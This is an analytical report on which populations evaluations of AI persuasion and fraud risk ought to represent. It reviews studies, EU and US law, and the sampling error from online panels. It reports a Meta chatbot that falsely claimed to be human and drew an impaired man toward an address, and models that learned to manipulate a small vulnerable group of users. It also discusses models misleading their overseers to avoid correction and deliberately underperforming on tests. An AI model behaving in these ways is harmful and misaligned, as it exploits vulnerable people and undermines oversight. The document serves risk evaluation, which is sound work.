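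Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, looked directly for groups that responded more strongly. In their experiments on national elections, people talked with a chatbot that supported one of two leading candidates. In both Canada and Poland, the candidate preferences of people who had talked to opposing chatbots differed by about 10 points out of 100. The researchers then searched for groups in which the effect differed, using a causal forest, an algorithm that repeatedly divides participants by their characteristics. These included age, education, income, trust in AI and everyday use of it.

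The effect was smaller for older participants in Poland, where age mattered most, and larger for people who trusted AI more in Canada, where that trust mattered most. If the Polish result is right, a sample with too many young people overstates how far a political chatbot would move the electorate. Older voters may be less affected only because they have firmer views of the candidates. But Lin and colleagues present both analyses as exploratory, and the characteristic that mattered most differed between the two countries. Subgroup findings like these often fail to replicate.

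The subject of the conversation made a much bigger difference. In the American presidential election, the gap between people who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot and people who talked to the pro-Trump one was 2.9 points. Lin and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among the 193 people without strong views on the measure, the gap between the two chatbots' groups was 22.7 points. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the ballot figure leaves out people with strong opinions.

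Researchers have studied education less than age. Coppock and colleagues found that people with and without college degrees respond similarly to most survey treatments. In the British trials by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reweighting for education and other factors also made little difference. Neither finding covers people whose education once protected them but whose judgement has since declined.

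### Direct tests on older people

In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) tested older people's cognition and then tried to change their minds. The researchers, at Kobe University in Japan, recruited 56 students aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83 from the participants in their earlier studies. They had originally found the older people by sampling at random from a register of residents, rather than through an online panel for paid studies. Only nine of the 74 had ever used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, compared with 47 of the 56 students.

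On the first day, everyone took a full intelligence test. On the second, they considered two moral dilemmas in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch dilemma, they can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge dilemma, they can stop it only by pushing a man off a bridge into its path. Participants rated from 1 to 6 how appropriate it would be to sacrifice the one person.

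An experimenter then reminded each participant of their answer and played a video of ChatGPT writing a reply that argued for the opposite view. Everyone who had given the same kind of answer saw the same text, which presented arguments from five perspectives without appealing to emotion. Participants read it aloud and rated the dilemma again.

| Changed sides after ChatGPT's argument | Students | Older adults |
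|---|---|---|
| Switch dilemma | 23% | 39% |
| Footbridge dilemma | 32% | 41% |

Across both dilemmas, older adults changed sides, meaning they crossed the middle of the scale, in 59 of 148 cases (40%), and students did so in 31 of 112 (28%). The difference fell just short of statistical significance. Older adults did move significantly further along the scale than students in the switch dilemma, but not in the footbridge one.

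The link with cognition appeared only in the footbridge dilemma. The 30 older adults who changed sides in that dilemma scored lower than the 44 who did not on nine of the ten parts of the intelligence test. On the part that asks what two things have in common, for instance, they averaged 21.2 points, compared with 25.0 for those who did not change sides. These scores are not adjusted for age, so the people who changed sides might have scored lower just because they were older. But in a separate analysis of all 130 participants, which used age-adjusted IQ scores, people with lower scores were also more likely to change sides in this dilemma.

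The result could easily be a fluke. The researchers made four comparisons between the test scores of people who changed sides and those who didn't, one for each age group in each dilemma, and only this one reached significance, just barely. They had not registered their analyses in advance, and they describe their hypothesis tests as exploratory.

It is also unclear how much of the effect came from AI, because no group read the same argument from a person or answered the question twice without reading an argument. Some people may have changed their answer because an experimenter questioned it. Older people may be more likely to do that out of politeness, or may be more impressed by a technology they had never used. Changing sides is also not a mistake when a dilemma has no right answer, and Tamura and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have updated their views sensibly.

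On the other hand, the study may understate the effect of impairment. No participant reported a history of dementia, and the older group's average IQ was 116, well above the norm of 100 for their age. If cognition made a difference among these people, it could make a larger difference in a group that included people with dementia. The participants also watched a video rather than talking to the chatbot, and in most trials a conversation persuades people more than a fixed text.

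General trust in AI, the most important characteristic in Canada, did not predict who changed sides in Kobe. Prior chatbot use didn't either, but this test was weak because so few older people had used one. In both dilemmas, people who had found the decision difficult were more likely to change sides. In the switch dilemma, people who had been less sure of their first answer were also more likely to change. Older adults were surer of their answers than the students but changed them at least as often.

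Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* describes a test much closer to fraud. In 2025, Reuters and Fred Heiding, a phishing researcher at Harvard University, sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older Americans who had volunteered without pay. The emails offered things like senior discounts or a chance to help a charity for the elderly. About 11% of them clicked on a link.

Since that is only about 12 people, the true rate among similar volunteers could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 18%. Reporters had also picked, from several dozen emails, the nine that looked most likely to work. A real criminal would do the same, but the result therefore applies to good phishing emails rather than typical ones.

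The trial had no younger participants, so it can't show whether older people click more often. Reuters cites a figure from Proofpoint, a cybersecurity company, whose clients' employees fell for 5.8% of the test emails they were sent in 2024. Comparing this figure with the trial's result doesn't show that older people are twice as easy to fool, because Reuters counted people and Proofpoint counted emails, the emails were different, and many employees know that their company sends tests.

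The trial also had no emails written by people, so it measures how susceptible participants were, not whether AI made the emails more effective. In an earlier study of university students led by Heiding, phishing emails from ChatGPT drew about as many clicks as emails written by humans. If that also holds for older people, the 11% would have been about the same had humans written the emails, and AI makes phishing more dangerous mainly by making it cheaper.

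Two of the people who clicked, a retired accountant aged 71 and a retired physician aged 85, spoke to Reuters. The physician had clicked on an offer of discounts without needing any, and couldn't explain why. The previous Christmas, the physician had given card details to a real scammer, though the bank blocked the payment. Two cases can't establish how common this is, but they do show that a professional career doesn't make someone immune.

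### Differences between countries

In the DeepMind study, results from India differed from those from Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American results differed from each other in only five of 12. Akbulut and colleagues take this as evidence that results from one place may not apply in another. They may be right, but these comparisons don't show it, because each one pooled people who used a chatbot with people who read cards.

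Suppose that 60% of Indian participants donate after talking to the chatbot and 50% after reading the cards, while in Britain the figures are 30% and 20%. The chatbot adds 10 percentage points in both countries. But if two thirds of participants talk to a chatbot, as in the DeepMind study, the combined rates are about 57% and 27%, a 30-point difference that has nothing to do with AI. Two countries could also have the same combined rate even though the chatbot had a large effect in one and none in the other.

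The actual differences went in both directions. Indian participants were more likely to sign petitions and give up money in the policy and health experiments, but less likely to move much further towards a view they already held. Whether they seem more or less susceptible therefore depends on whether donations or beliefs are measured.

The experiments also differed by country. Indian participants discussed different policies and considered different funds. Their steady fund might gain 12% in a good year and lose 5% in a bad one, compared with 8% and 2% in the British and American version. They read that they could lose "part or all" of the bonus they staked, while everyone else read that they could lose half, although the payout table showed a worst loss of half in all three countries. Any of these differences could change how many people took the risk.

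Akbulut and colleagues could settle the question with data they already have, by calculating the gap between the chatbot and the cards for each country and comparing the gaps. They could do the same for age groups if they recorded participants' ages. The country results are a good reason to adapt an evaluation to local conditions, but until someone makes this comparison, they don't show whether AI persuades Indians more or less than anyone else.

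### Chatbots outside the laboratory

In August 2025, Reuters reported the death of a 76-year-old man from New Jersey who had been cognitively impaired since a stroke. He had been exchanging romantic messages with a Meta chatbot with the persona of a young woman. The chatbot assured him it was a real person, invited him to visit and gave him an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train there and died of his injuries.

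One case can't show how often this happens, or whether AI was more convincing than a human with a fake profile would have been. But the large trials would probably miss this kind of influence. Most participants in an online study would not pack a bag to meet a chatbot, so the study would find an effect close to zero, which would be accurate for nearly everyone but him. An argument about rail policy, by contrast, may move him and a healthy person of the same age by similar amounts.

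The case also differs from a scam in that nobody was trying to rob him. The conversation could become dangerous without Meta or anyone else knowing that he was impaired, because a chatbot that flirts with everyone will do the most harm to the few people who believe it.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model can also learn to treat such people differently. They trained language models to win positive feedback from simulated users, much as a company might train a chatbot on people's ratings of its replies. Some simulated users rewarded manipulative replies. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving normally with the rest.

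The users in this study were other language models playing roles, and real people may give fewer clues about how they will react. The study therefore shows that training on feedback can produce this behaviour, but not that any chatbot on the market has it. If a chatbot did behave this way, an unrepresentative sample would distort measures of its propensity as well as its efficacy. The DeepMind researchers counted manipulative tactics in conversations with crowdworkers. A model that used those tactics only on confused or lonely people could score low on such a test, because the sample would include few of them.

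In the study by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, the models used information about people to select whom to manipulate. This is a different problem from the personalisation that the political trials tested, where a chatbot used such information to choose a better argument and gained very little.

### Do findings about politics apply to fraud?

AI probably influences some people more than others, but a fraudster with a plausible story doesn't need an impaired victim. In the trials of AI against experts, attentive members of an online panel were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether the listener felt that the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05), and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. The AI's advantage also carried over from opinions to real donations, although Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues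 compared subgroups only on opinions.

But results vary widely between topics, even with the same model. The DeepMind study compared the odds that someone moved much further towards a view they already leaned to with the manipulative chatbot and with the cards. The odds with the chatbot were 4.8 times as high in finance, 1.5 times as high in policy and no higher in health. This is partly because the cards had this effect on only 17% of people in finance, compared with 47% in policy and 58% in health. Akbulut and colleagues still conclude that results in any one of the three topics are not a good guide to results in the others. If political results don't predict what happens in a harmless investment task, they are unlikely to predict what happens when someone impersonates a bank.

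The methods of persuasion differ as well. The AI in the expert trials seems to have won by supplying information, with about 37 checkable claims per conversation. At human speed and length, it made only about 12 and lost its lead. A caller who says that criminals are emptying your account makes perhaps two or three claims and relies mainly on fear. In DeepMind's policy conversations, people who received appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change their minds, possibly because the chatbot tried those tactics on people who were already resisting. But many of the most expensive scams depend on fear, so we shouldn't infer from this result that it doesn't work in fraud.

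When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after their conversations about policy, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring for elections but less so for fraud, because a fraudster needs the victim to be convinced only until the money has gone.

The most important difference, however, is how the effect is spread across people. Political trials measure an average shift in opinion to which many participants contribute a little, so leaving out a small group hardly changes the result. In most scams, nearly everyone refuses and a few people lose a great deal. The result depends on the few who are easiest to convince, and we can learn little about them from evidence that average people respond alike. In the Chicago experiment with the fake government agency, for instance, among people who spoke to the caller, those with dementia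 were much more likely to comply. The caller was human, so the gap reflects a difference in susceptibility rather than an effect of AI, which might widen the gap, narrow it or leave it unchanged.

An online panel is probably good enough for comparing how persuasive two models are on political questions. Results from such a panel are weak evidence about how many people an AI scammer would defraud, especially among people with cognitive impairment. To measure that, researchers would have to try the same harmless imitation of a scam on people with and without cognitive impairment, using an AI caller for some and a human caller for others.

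## Which population should an evaluation aim to represent?

An experiment on people with and without cognitive impairment would show how an AI scammer affects each group, but not how much each result should count when a company decides whether to release a model. That weighting depends on the threat, because an election's outcome depends on the whole electorate, while a scammer makes money from the few people who pay. A developer could make a reasonable case for at least five populations.

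### Five candidate populations

The general public is the obvious default. Researchers can check a sample of the public against official statistics, so a company would find it hard to pick participants who make its model look safe. Averaging over the public also counts everyone equally, which makes sense when the harm consists of many small changes of mind. But a severe effect on a small group almost disappears in the average.

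A developer might instead test its model on people like its actual users, since they are the people the model could directly persuade. Akbulut and colleagues make a similar recommendation, to test a model in the subject areas and countries where people are likely to use it. Some panel samples look better by this standard, such as the frequent AI users in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, who represent the public poorly but may resemble a chatbot's users fairly well. The developer would still have to decide whether to count users or conversations, because someone who asks for advice 50 times a week has far more chances to be misled than someone who asks once.

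Data on chatbot users would miss many victims of AI-assisted crime, because a person who gets a phishing email written by a chatbot may never have used one. The case for testing the people scammers approach is that scammers decide who is exposed. But only the scammers know whom they approach, and their targets can change quickly. If automated calls cost almost nothing, a gang that used to phone only homeowners may start phoning everybody.

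The people who bear most of the harm are a natural choice if the purpose of testing is to prevent harm. A harm-weighted estimate counts each group in proportion to the harm it would suffer. In the FBI's figures, people over 60 account for a larger share of losses than of complaints, so their results would count for more than their numbers suggest. If researchers measure harm only in money, however, a millionaire who loses $100,000 counts as much as 100 people who each lose their last $1,000. Researchers may therefore prefer to measure losses as a share of savings, and they would also need some way to count distress, illness and death.

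The argument for testing the most susceptible identifiable group is that it is cautious. If a chatbot can't deceive the people who are easiest to deceive, it probably can't deceive many others, so one fairly small study could provide reassurance about everyone. The group has to be defined by something researchers can recruit for, such as a diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment, rather than by gullibility itself.

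An evaluation that aims to represent the most susceptible people has two weaknesses. Who is easiest to deceive may differ from one scam to the next, as the FBI's figures on fake technical support and job scams suggest. A highly susceptible group can also leave little room to measure any increase caused by AI. In the Chicago experiment with the fake government agency, 79% of the people with dementia who spoke to the human caller complied, so an AI caller could have raised that rate by at most 21 percentage points.

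### Matching the population to the threat

No single population suits every threat. The table gives a suitable one for each of six.

| Threat | Population to represent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Election influence | The electorate | Every vote counts the same |
| Everyday advice | The model's users, weighted by how much they use it | Only people who ask for advice can follow it |
| Mass scams | Everyone attackers can reach | Attackers contact people with little selection |
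| Targeted scams | People attackers select, weighted by potential loss | A few large losses make up most of the damage |
| Long-term companionship | Regular users of companion chatbots, with extra lonely or cognitively impaired people | The worst harm may fall on very few users |
| Manipulation of staff who oversee AI | Trained professionals who do this work | Only their decisions matter for this threat |

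An evaluation of election persuasion should represent voters rather than all adults. The difference matters if turnout varies with age, because the chatbots in the Polish experiment by Lin and colleagues persuaded older participants less.

Evaluations of mass and targeted scams need different samples, even if the scammer tells the same story. Someone who sends a million messages may profit if one person in a thousand replies, and the victims could come from almost any group. A fraudster who spends weeks on each target will look for people with savings. A test on panel members would probably be more informative about the mass scam, if it were large enough to detect a rare response.

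Companion chatbots are hard to test on newcomers. De Freitas and colleagues used a nationally representative sample, which is good for estimating effects on the average adult but less informative about someone who has talked to the same chatbot every night for a year. To study people like that, researchers would need to recruit those who already have such a relationship and follow them over time. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship and romance among the settings their experiments did not cover.

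An evaluation of whether a model can manipulate its overseers needs to sample people who do oversight work. AI developers rely on staff to review what AI agents have done, approve risky actions and judge whether a model is safe to release. A model that misled these staff could avoid correction. Testing it on pensioners, or even on a perfectly representative sample of the public, would not show whether it could mislead them.

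Trained staff may be harder to fool because they know how models fail and expect tricks. But they may also have hundreds of decisions to review, and people may stop checking a system that is nearly always right. A realistic test would give them their usual tools, colleagues and deadlines. One company may employ only a few dozen of them, so even testing all of them would give an imprecise estimate.

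### How consumer law treats credulous people

Courts and regulators faced a similar choice when deciding whose understanding makes an advertisement deceptive. In *FTC v. Standard Education Society* (1937), the US Supreme Court said that laws protect "the trusting as well as the suspicious".

A lower court went further in *Charles of the Ritz Distributors Corp. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1944). The company had sold about $1 million worth of Rejuvenescence Cream, a make-up base, with advertisements that promised youthful skin. It argued that it couldn't have deceived anyone, since no straight-thinking person would believe that a cream could make them young again. The court replied that the law protects the public, "that vast multitude which includes the ignorant, the unthinking and the credulous". The FTC didn't have to produce a deceived customer, because it only had to show that the advertisements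 could deceive.

The FTC later limited this protection. In a 1963 case, it reasoned that a few people may believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but bakers are not liable for their mistake. The agency quoted that passage when it set out a general policy in a letter to Congress, over the dissent of two commissioners. Under that policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances, and misleading a significant minority of those consumers is enough (FTC, 1983).

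When a seller targets a particular group, the FTC considers how the practice would affect an ordinary member of that group. Its examples include children, the elderly and the terminally ill, who may be especially open to exaggerated claims of a cure. Under the same rule, the FTC can expect more of a knowledgeable audience, so it judges a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know. The same reasoning supports using trained staff to test whether an AI can manipulate its overseers.

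*Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), the European Union's law on unfair commercial practices, uses as its default standard the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. As in America, if a trader aims a practice at a group, the standard becomes the average member of that group.

Article 5(3) of the directive adds an exception that applies whatever the trader's aim. If a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group, and the trader could reasonably have foreseen this, regulators judge the practice by the average member of that group. The group must be particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", as the chapter *Unfair Commercial Practices* puts it.

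Foreseeability is a useful idea for general-purpose chatbots. A rule about targeting would hardly cover the cognitively impaired man who died on his way to meet a Meta chatbot. But a company with a very large number of users can expect some to be cognitively impaired, and could therefore include such people in its tests.

The average member of a group can still be the wrong person to study if the group is too broad. Most older people have no cognitive impairment, so a regulator or researcher who treats "the elderly" as the vulnerable group will mostly learn about cognitively healthy people.

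Consumer law is also meant to determine when a seller should be held responsible, and it would be unfair to punish sellers for every possible misunderstanding. A risk evaluation is meant to estimate how much harm will happen, and a victim's loss is just as large if a reasonable person would have avoided it. The legal standards are therefore a better guide to what a developer should be held responsible for than to who will be harmed.

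### What EU law requires in late 2026

The EU's AI Act deals with vulnerable people and manipulation testing in separate places. According to the law firm Wiggin, Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if a system has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A company could therefore break the rule without intending to.

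The European Commission's guidelines allow "lawful persuasion". According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a system is likely to qualify if it is transparent, makes free and informed consent possible and complies with other laws. For the related ban on manipulative techniques, the guidelines count physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists the vulnerability of the people affected as one factor in deciding whether harm is significant.

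In June 2026 the European Parliament approved changes to simplify the AI Act while keeping its main provisions, as it announced in *AI Act* (2026). On 2 December, new bans took effect on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports that these bans are on the same list as the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities and carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

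Article 5(1)(b) makes a system's effect on old, disabled or poor people a legal question, though it doesn't require companies to run experiments. A company that has tested only online panel members would have little evidence to answer that question.

The testing rules apply to the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025), although this isn't conclusive evidence. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since August 2026, including by demanding access to a model or recalling it. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

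*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the code for general-purpose AI (GPAI), requires every signatory to assess four risks, one of which is harmful manipulation. It defines this risk as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs "by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". This definition clearly covers election influence and probably covers mass scams. It does not obviously cover a fraudster who spends weeks deceiving one widow or a companion chatbot that misleads one confused user, unless regulators consider many such cases together.

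The staff who oversee AI could count as high-stakes decision-makers. Deception of overseers also comes up under loss of control, another of the four risks. The code's definition of deception includes a model detecting a test and deliberately doing badly on it.

The code requires signatories to run evaluations with "external validity", which it defines as results that can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test. This definition does not cover how people respond to the model. The tests must also match the context in which people are expected to use the model, but the code's examples concern software and tools rather than users. The code mentions vulnerable groups in its examples of background research, which include interviews and surveys on how models affect people.

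A developer could therefore follow the code by testing a sample from an online panel. It might not need human participants at all, because the listed methods include benchmarks and simulations, though it would have to show that its method suited the risk. The code also calls for measurable tiers of risk, based on what a model can do. A model's ability to manipulate depends on whom it is talking to, and the code lets the developer choose which people to measure it on.

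The monitoring rules may widen the range of people considered. Signatories must report a death within ten days of learning that their model was involved, and serious harm to health or property within 15 days. The reports must describe the victim or affected group. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the Commission's AI Office discussed using data on real-world use to complement pre-release tests at a meeting in July. Such data could help developers choose better samples, but would miss most victims who never learned that AI was involved.

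### Would protecting vulnerable people restrict everyone else?

If a model had to be harmless to the most susceptible people before release, few useful systems might pass, because somebody will misunderstand even honest advice. A chatbot that explains why someone should take their blood pressure tablets could sway a person with dementia as easily as a swindler could, and a test that only counts how many people change their minds would not distinguish the chatbot from the swindler.

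A developer can include a group in a test without letting that group's results alone decide how the product works for everyone. It can report the group's results separately and look for a remedy that barely affects other people. Most users would lose almost nothing if a companion chatbot never claimed to be human or invited them to an address. Such a rule might have kept the man from New Jersey at home. It also doesn't require the company to guess who is impaired, which matters because Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed that models can learn to use such information to manipulate people.

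EU law also protects vulnerable people without banning everything that might influence them. Article 5(3) of the consumer directive still allows obvious exaggeration in advertising, and the AI Act permits lawful persuasion. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* interprets the Act's bans on manipulation and exploitation as preserving people's ability to make autonomous decisions. On this reading, the bans are meant to keep others from interfering with a person's choices without making those choices for the person.

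The objection is stronger when a safeguard would inconvenience everyone, for instance if a chatbot refused to discuss investments at all. People who use it to avoid bad investments would lose that help. To decide whether the loss is worth accepting, a developer needs to know how much the safeguard would help the few people most at risk, and it can't learn that from a sample that excludes them.

### Is it ageist to call older people vulnerable?

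Regulators often treat old age as a weakness in itself. The FTC's policy mentions the elderly alongside children and the terminally ill, and the Czech National Bank's *Unfair commercial practices* includes senior citizens among its examples of vulnerable persons. Many older people could fairly object, since older adults report losing money to fraud slightly less often than younger adults, and the older participants in *Spot the Scam* caught about as many scams as the students did. The label can also cause harm if a bank treats every 75-year-old customer as confused.

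Leaving older people out of experiments is no more respectful than assuming they are easy to fool. They are a large part of the population and suffer the largest losses, which is reason enough to include them. If they resist a chatbot better than younger people do, an evaluation should report that too.

When the concern is impaired judgement, researchers should select participants by a cognitive test instead of by age. Age is still useful for finding participants, since dementia is far more common at 85 than at 45. But old age shouldn't be the only characteristic researchers look for, because young people report some crimes, such as sextortion, far more often than older people do.

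### What if vulnerability comes and goes?

Grief, debt or isolation can make a normally careful person easier to deceive for a few weeks or months. A healthy 40-year-old whose partner has just died may be in more danger than an 80-year-old on an ordinary day. If so, a fixed list of vulnerable groups will miss many people who need protection.

Suppose that 5% of adults go through a crisis each year and that it lasts three months. On any given day, 1.25% of adults would be in one, so a study of 1,000 people would include 12 or 13. It would probably include fewer, because people in mourning, for example, are less likely to take paid surveys. Yet over ten years, up to half of all adults would have a crisis.

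The AI Act's reference to a social or economic situation could apply to someone in debt. The law firm Freshfields gives the example of AI pricing that exploits poorer people's circumstances to charge them more for insurance. Recent bereavement is harder to fit under that wording, or under the consumer directive's list of infirmity, age and credulity.

Another approach keeps the ordinary person as the standard but accounts for their circumstances. The Czech National Bank describes a group of people invited to a restaurant after a long bus ride with nothing to eat or drink. It presents this as a general unfair practice, not one aimed at vulnerable persons. The passengers may be average consumers, but they are tired and hungry. The FTC's phrase about acting reasonably "in the circumstances" allows the same reasoning.

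Researchers could do something similar by asking participants about recent losses, debts and loneliness, or by testing the same people at different times. They should not assume which circumstances matter, because even the findings on loneliness differ between the Japanese survey and the Chicago experiment.

An evaluation still needs to include people with lasting impairments. Someone with dementia is likely to get worse and may never realise that money is missing, whereas a grieving person usually recovers and may then notice a suspicious payment and call the bank.

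## How far can the wrong sample distort an estimate of risk?

A developer may know which population an evaluation should represent but have only an online panel to test. The size of the resulting error depends on what the developer is estimating. The same participants and the same scam can yield a nearly correct estimate of how many people comply but an estimate of their losses that is only a fifth of the true figure. A comparison between two models may be correct even if both of those estimates are wrong.

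### The error in an average

To calculate the error, divide the population into groups. Let *p* be a group's share of the target population, *s* its share of the sample, and *t* the treatment effect in that group. The true average effect is the sum of *p* × *t* over all the groups, while the study reports the sum of *s* × *t*. The difference is the error:

error = sum of (*s* − *p*) × *t* over all groups

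Each set of shares adds up to 100%, so the differences between *s* and *p* add up to zero. If *t* is the same in every group, the errors cancel, so any sample gives the right average. *Using Auxiliary Data to Boost Precision in the Analysis of A/B Tests* (2023), which concerns experiments on an educational website, points out that even when effects vary, an unrepresentative sample causes no error if the ways it is unrepresentative are unrelated to that variation. For instance, a panel with too many graduates gives the right average if graduates and non-graduates respond alike.

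The paper calls this kind of error external bias. Internal bias is an error in measuring the effect on the participants themselves. The total error is the sum of the two, so they can partly cancel. If pasted-in chatbot replies hid some of the AI's effect and an unusually persuadable panel exaggerated it, the estimate could be right by accident, but the researchers couldn't tell.

The formula also works with a compliance rate in place of *t*. In the example below, a scammer approaches people from three groups: general adults (younger people without cognitive impairment), older adults without impairment, and impaired adults. All the figures are invented.

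| | General adults | Older adults | Impaired adults | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 85% | 12% | 3% | 100% |
| Compliance | 2% | 3% | 12% | 2.42% |
| Loss per victim | $500 | $2,000 | $10,000 | about $2,136 |
| Expected loss per person approached | $10 | $60 | $1,200 | $51.70 |
| Share of all losses | 16% | 14% | 70% | 100% |

A study that recruited only general adults would report a compliance rate of 2.0%, when the true rate is 2.42%. In the formula, the surplus of general adults contributes (100% − 85%) × 2%, or 0.30 percentage points. The missing older adults contribute −12% × 3% and the missing impaired adults −3% × 12%, or −0.36 points each. The total error is −0.42 points, so the study underestimates compliance by about a sixth. With 1,000 participants, sampling error alone could be twice as large.

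Leaving a small group out of a sample can change an average only slightly. Even if every impaired adult complied and nobody else did, omitting them would change the population's compliance rate by only three percentage points. That error hardly matters in a study of public opinion, but a scam's entire compliance rate may be under three percent.

A sample can also hide the variation that would show it is unrepresentative. *Overlap violations in external validity* (2024) examines what happens when part of the target population cannot enter the sample. The more alike the participants are, the more uniform their responses will look, and a researcher may conclude that the result would hold anywhere. In the invented example, a study of the general adult population could divide participants by sex, income and education, find 2% compliance in every subgroup, and still miss the group that complies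 six times as often. Differences in experience with AI could create the same problem. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that results from relatively AI-literate participants may not transfer to people who have used AI less.

### From compliance to losses

To estimate harm, researchers need two more quantities for each group. Let *e* be exposure, *q* susceptibility, and *L* the average loss of a person who complies. Then:

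expected harm per person = sum of *p* × *e* × *q* × *L* over all groups

If the scammer reaches everyone, *e* is 1. General adults then contribute 85% × 2% × $500, or $8.50. Older adults contribute $7.20 and impaired adults $36, for a total expected loss of $51.70. Measuring only general adults would give an expected loss of 2% × $500, or $10. That sample was off by a sixth on compliance, but it underestimates losses by a factor of about five because the people it leaves out comply more often and lose more when they do.

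The example assumes a rather large gap in susceptibility. In the Chicago experiment with the fake government agency, people with dementia who spoke to the caller were only about 1.6 times as likely as others to comply. If impaired adults in the example were 1.6 times as susceptible as older adults, they would comply 4.8% of the time, and the expected loss would be $30.10. If all three groups complied at 2%, the expected loss would be $19.30. The study would then have measured susceptibility correctly but would still underestimate losses by almost half, because it assumed that every victim loses $500.

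Lower exposure among impaired adults would also reduce the expected loss. If the scammer reached only half of them but still reached everyone else, the loss would fall from $51.70 to $33.70 per person in the population.

If a developer tries to fix the estimate by taking losses from another source, the result depends on which average they use. Across everyone in the example, whether or not they comply, the average amount at stake is $965. Multiplying that by the true compliance rate of 2.42% gives about $23, less than half the correct figure, because the people with the most to lose are also the most likely to comply. The average loss among actual victims, $2,136, already reflects that pattern. Multiplying it by the panel's 2% compliance rate gives about $43, which is a sixth too low because the panel's rate is too low by the same proportion.

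Combining panel results with good data on victims could produce a reasonable estimate of total losses. But complaint data overrepresent large losses and cover only existing scams. If a new AI scam attracts different victims, the average loss from past complaints no longer applies.

The direction of the error can also change. Suppose 12% of general adults, 3% of older adults and 2% of impaired adults fall for a fake job offer, the reverse of the earlier rates. A study of general adults would then overestimate compliance, reporting 12% when the true rate is 10.62%. With the same losses per victim as before, it would estimate harm at $60 per person when the true figure is $64.20. That estimate is only slightly low because the extra victims in the sample nearly offset the missing large losses. If every victim lost $500, the true figure would be $53.10 and the study would overestimate harm as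 well. Researchers therefore need to know something about both the scam and its victims to tell which way a panel errs.

### When scammers choose whom to approach

A scammer who could identify impaired adults and phoned only them, rather than everyone, would take an average of $1,200 per person, 120 times the estimate from the study of general adults. Even rough selection would make a large difference. If impaired adults made up 30% of the names on a list, and the rest came from the other two groups in their usual proportions, the expected loss would be about $371 per name, seven times the figure for the whole population.

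Scammers can seldom buy a list of gullible people, but they may be able to get gullible people to identify themselves. Herley (2012) argued in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that implausible emails about secret fortunes serve this purpose. In an online catalogue of scam emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and 34% named another West African country, even though many people already associated such stories with fraud.

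Sending the first email takes a scammer almost no effort. The work begins when somebody replies, because the scammer must then correspond with that person, perhaps for weeks, and gets nothing if they back out before paying. A believable email would attract many people who later become suspicious, whereas a ridiculous one puts off nearly all of them at the start, so the few who answer are much more likely to pay. On this account, the scammer accepts fewer victims in return for far fewer wasted conversations.

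Herley calls people who would pay "viable" targets. Let *d* be their share of the population, *G* the net gain from each of them, and *C* the cost of a conversation that leads nowhere. A scammer who talks to everyone makes a profit only if:

*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*)

If 1% of people are viable, engaging with everyone is profitable only when the gain from each viable person is more than 99 times the cost of a failed conversation. Otherwise the scammer has to be selective and will miss some victims. In one of Herley's examples, the scammer can pick the viable person out of a pair 90% of the time, and a success brings in nine times what a failure costs. When 1% of the population is viable, the most profitable strategy is to engage with 34% of viable people and 1.3% of everyone else. The other 66% of viable people escape because finding them would cost the scammer more than they would bring in.

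The same model shows what might happen if AI made conversations cheaper. Suppose the cost falls by a factor of 11, so that the gain is 99 times the cost, and nothing else changes. The scammer then does best by engaging with 82% of viable people and 18% of the rest. In a population of 100,000, the number of victims rises from 340 to about 820, and the number of fruitless conversations rises from about 1,300 to 18,000. The share of viable people among those the scammer talks to falls from 21% to 4%.

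Cheaper conversations would therefore let scammers do more damage in total, but their targets would look more like the general public. If conversations cost nothing, as Herley puts it, there is "little point in restraint". A sample of ordinary adults would then be a better guide than it is today to how often a scammer's targets comply, but it would still be a poor guide to losses, because impaired adults would remain in the population and still lose the most.

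Schneier and Raghavan (2023) replied directly to this argument in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*. They contend that the labour of persuading people has limited scams more than the number of replies has, and that language models remove this limit because one person with a laptop can run thousands of conversations at once. They also expect the pool of potential victims to grow, because a subtle and adaptable chatbot will fool more people than a story about a king's fortune. In Herley's terms, *d* would rise and *C* would fall.

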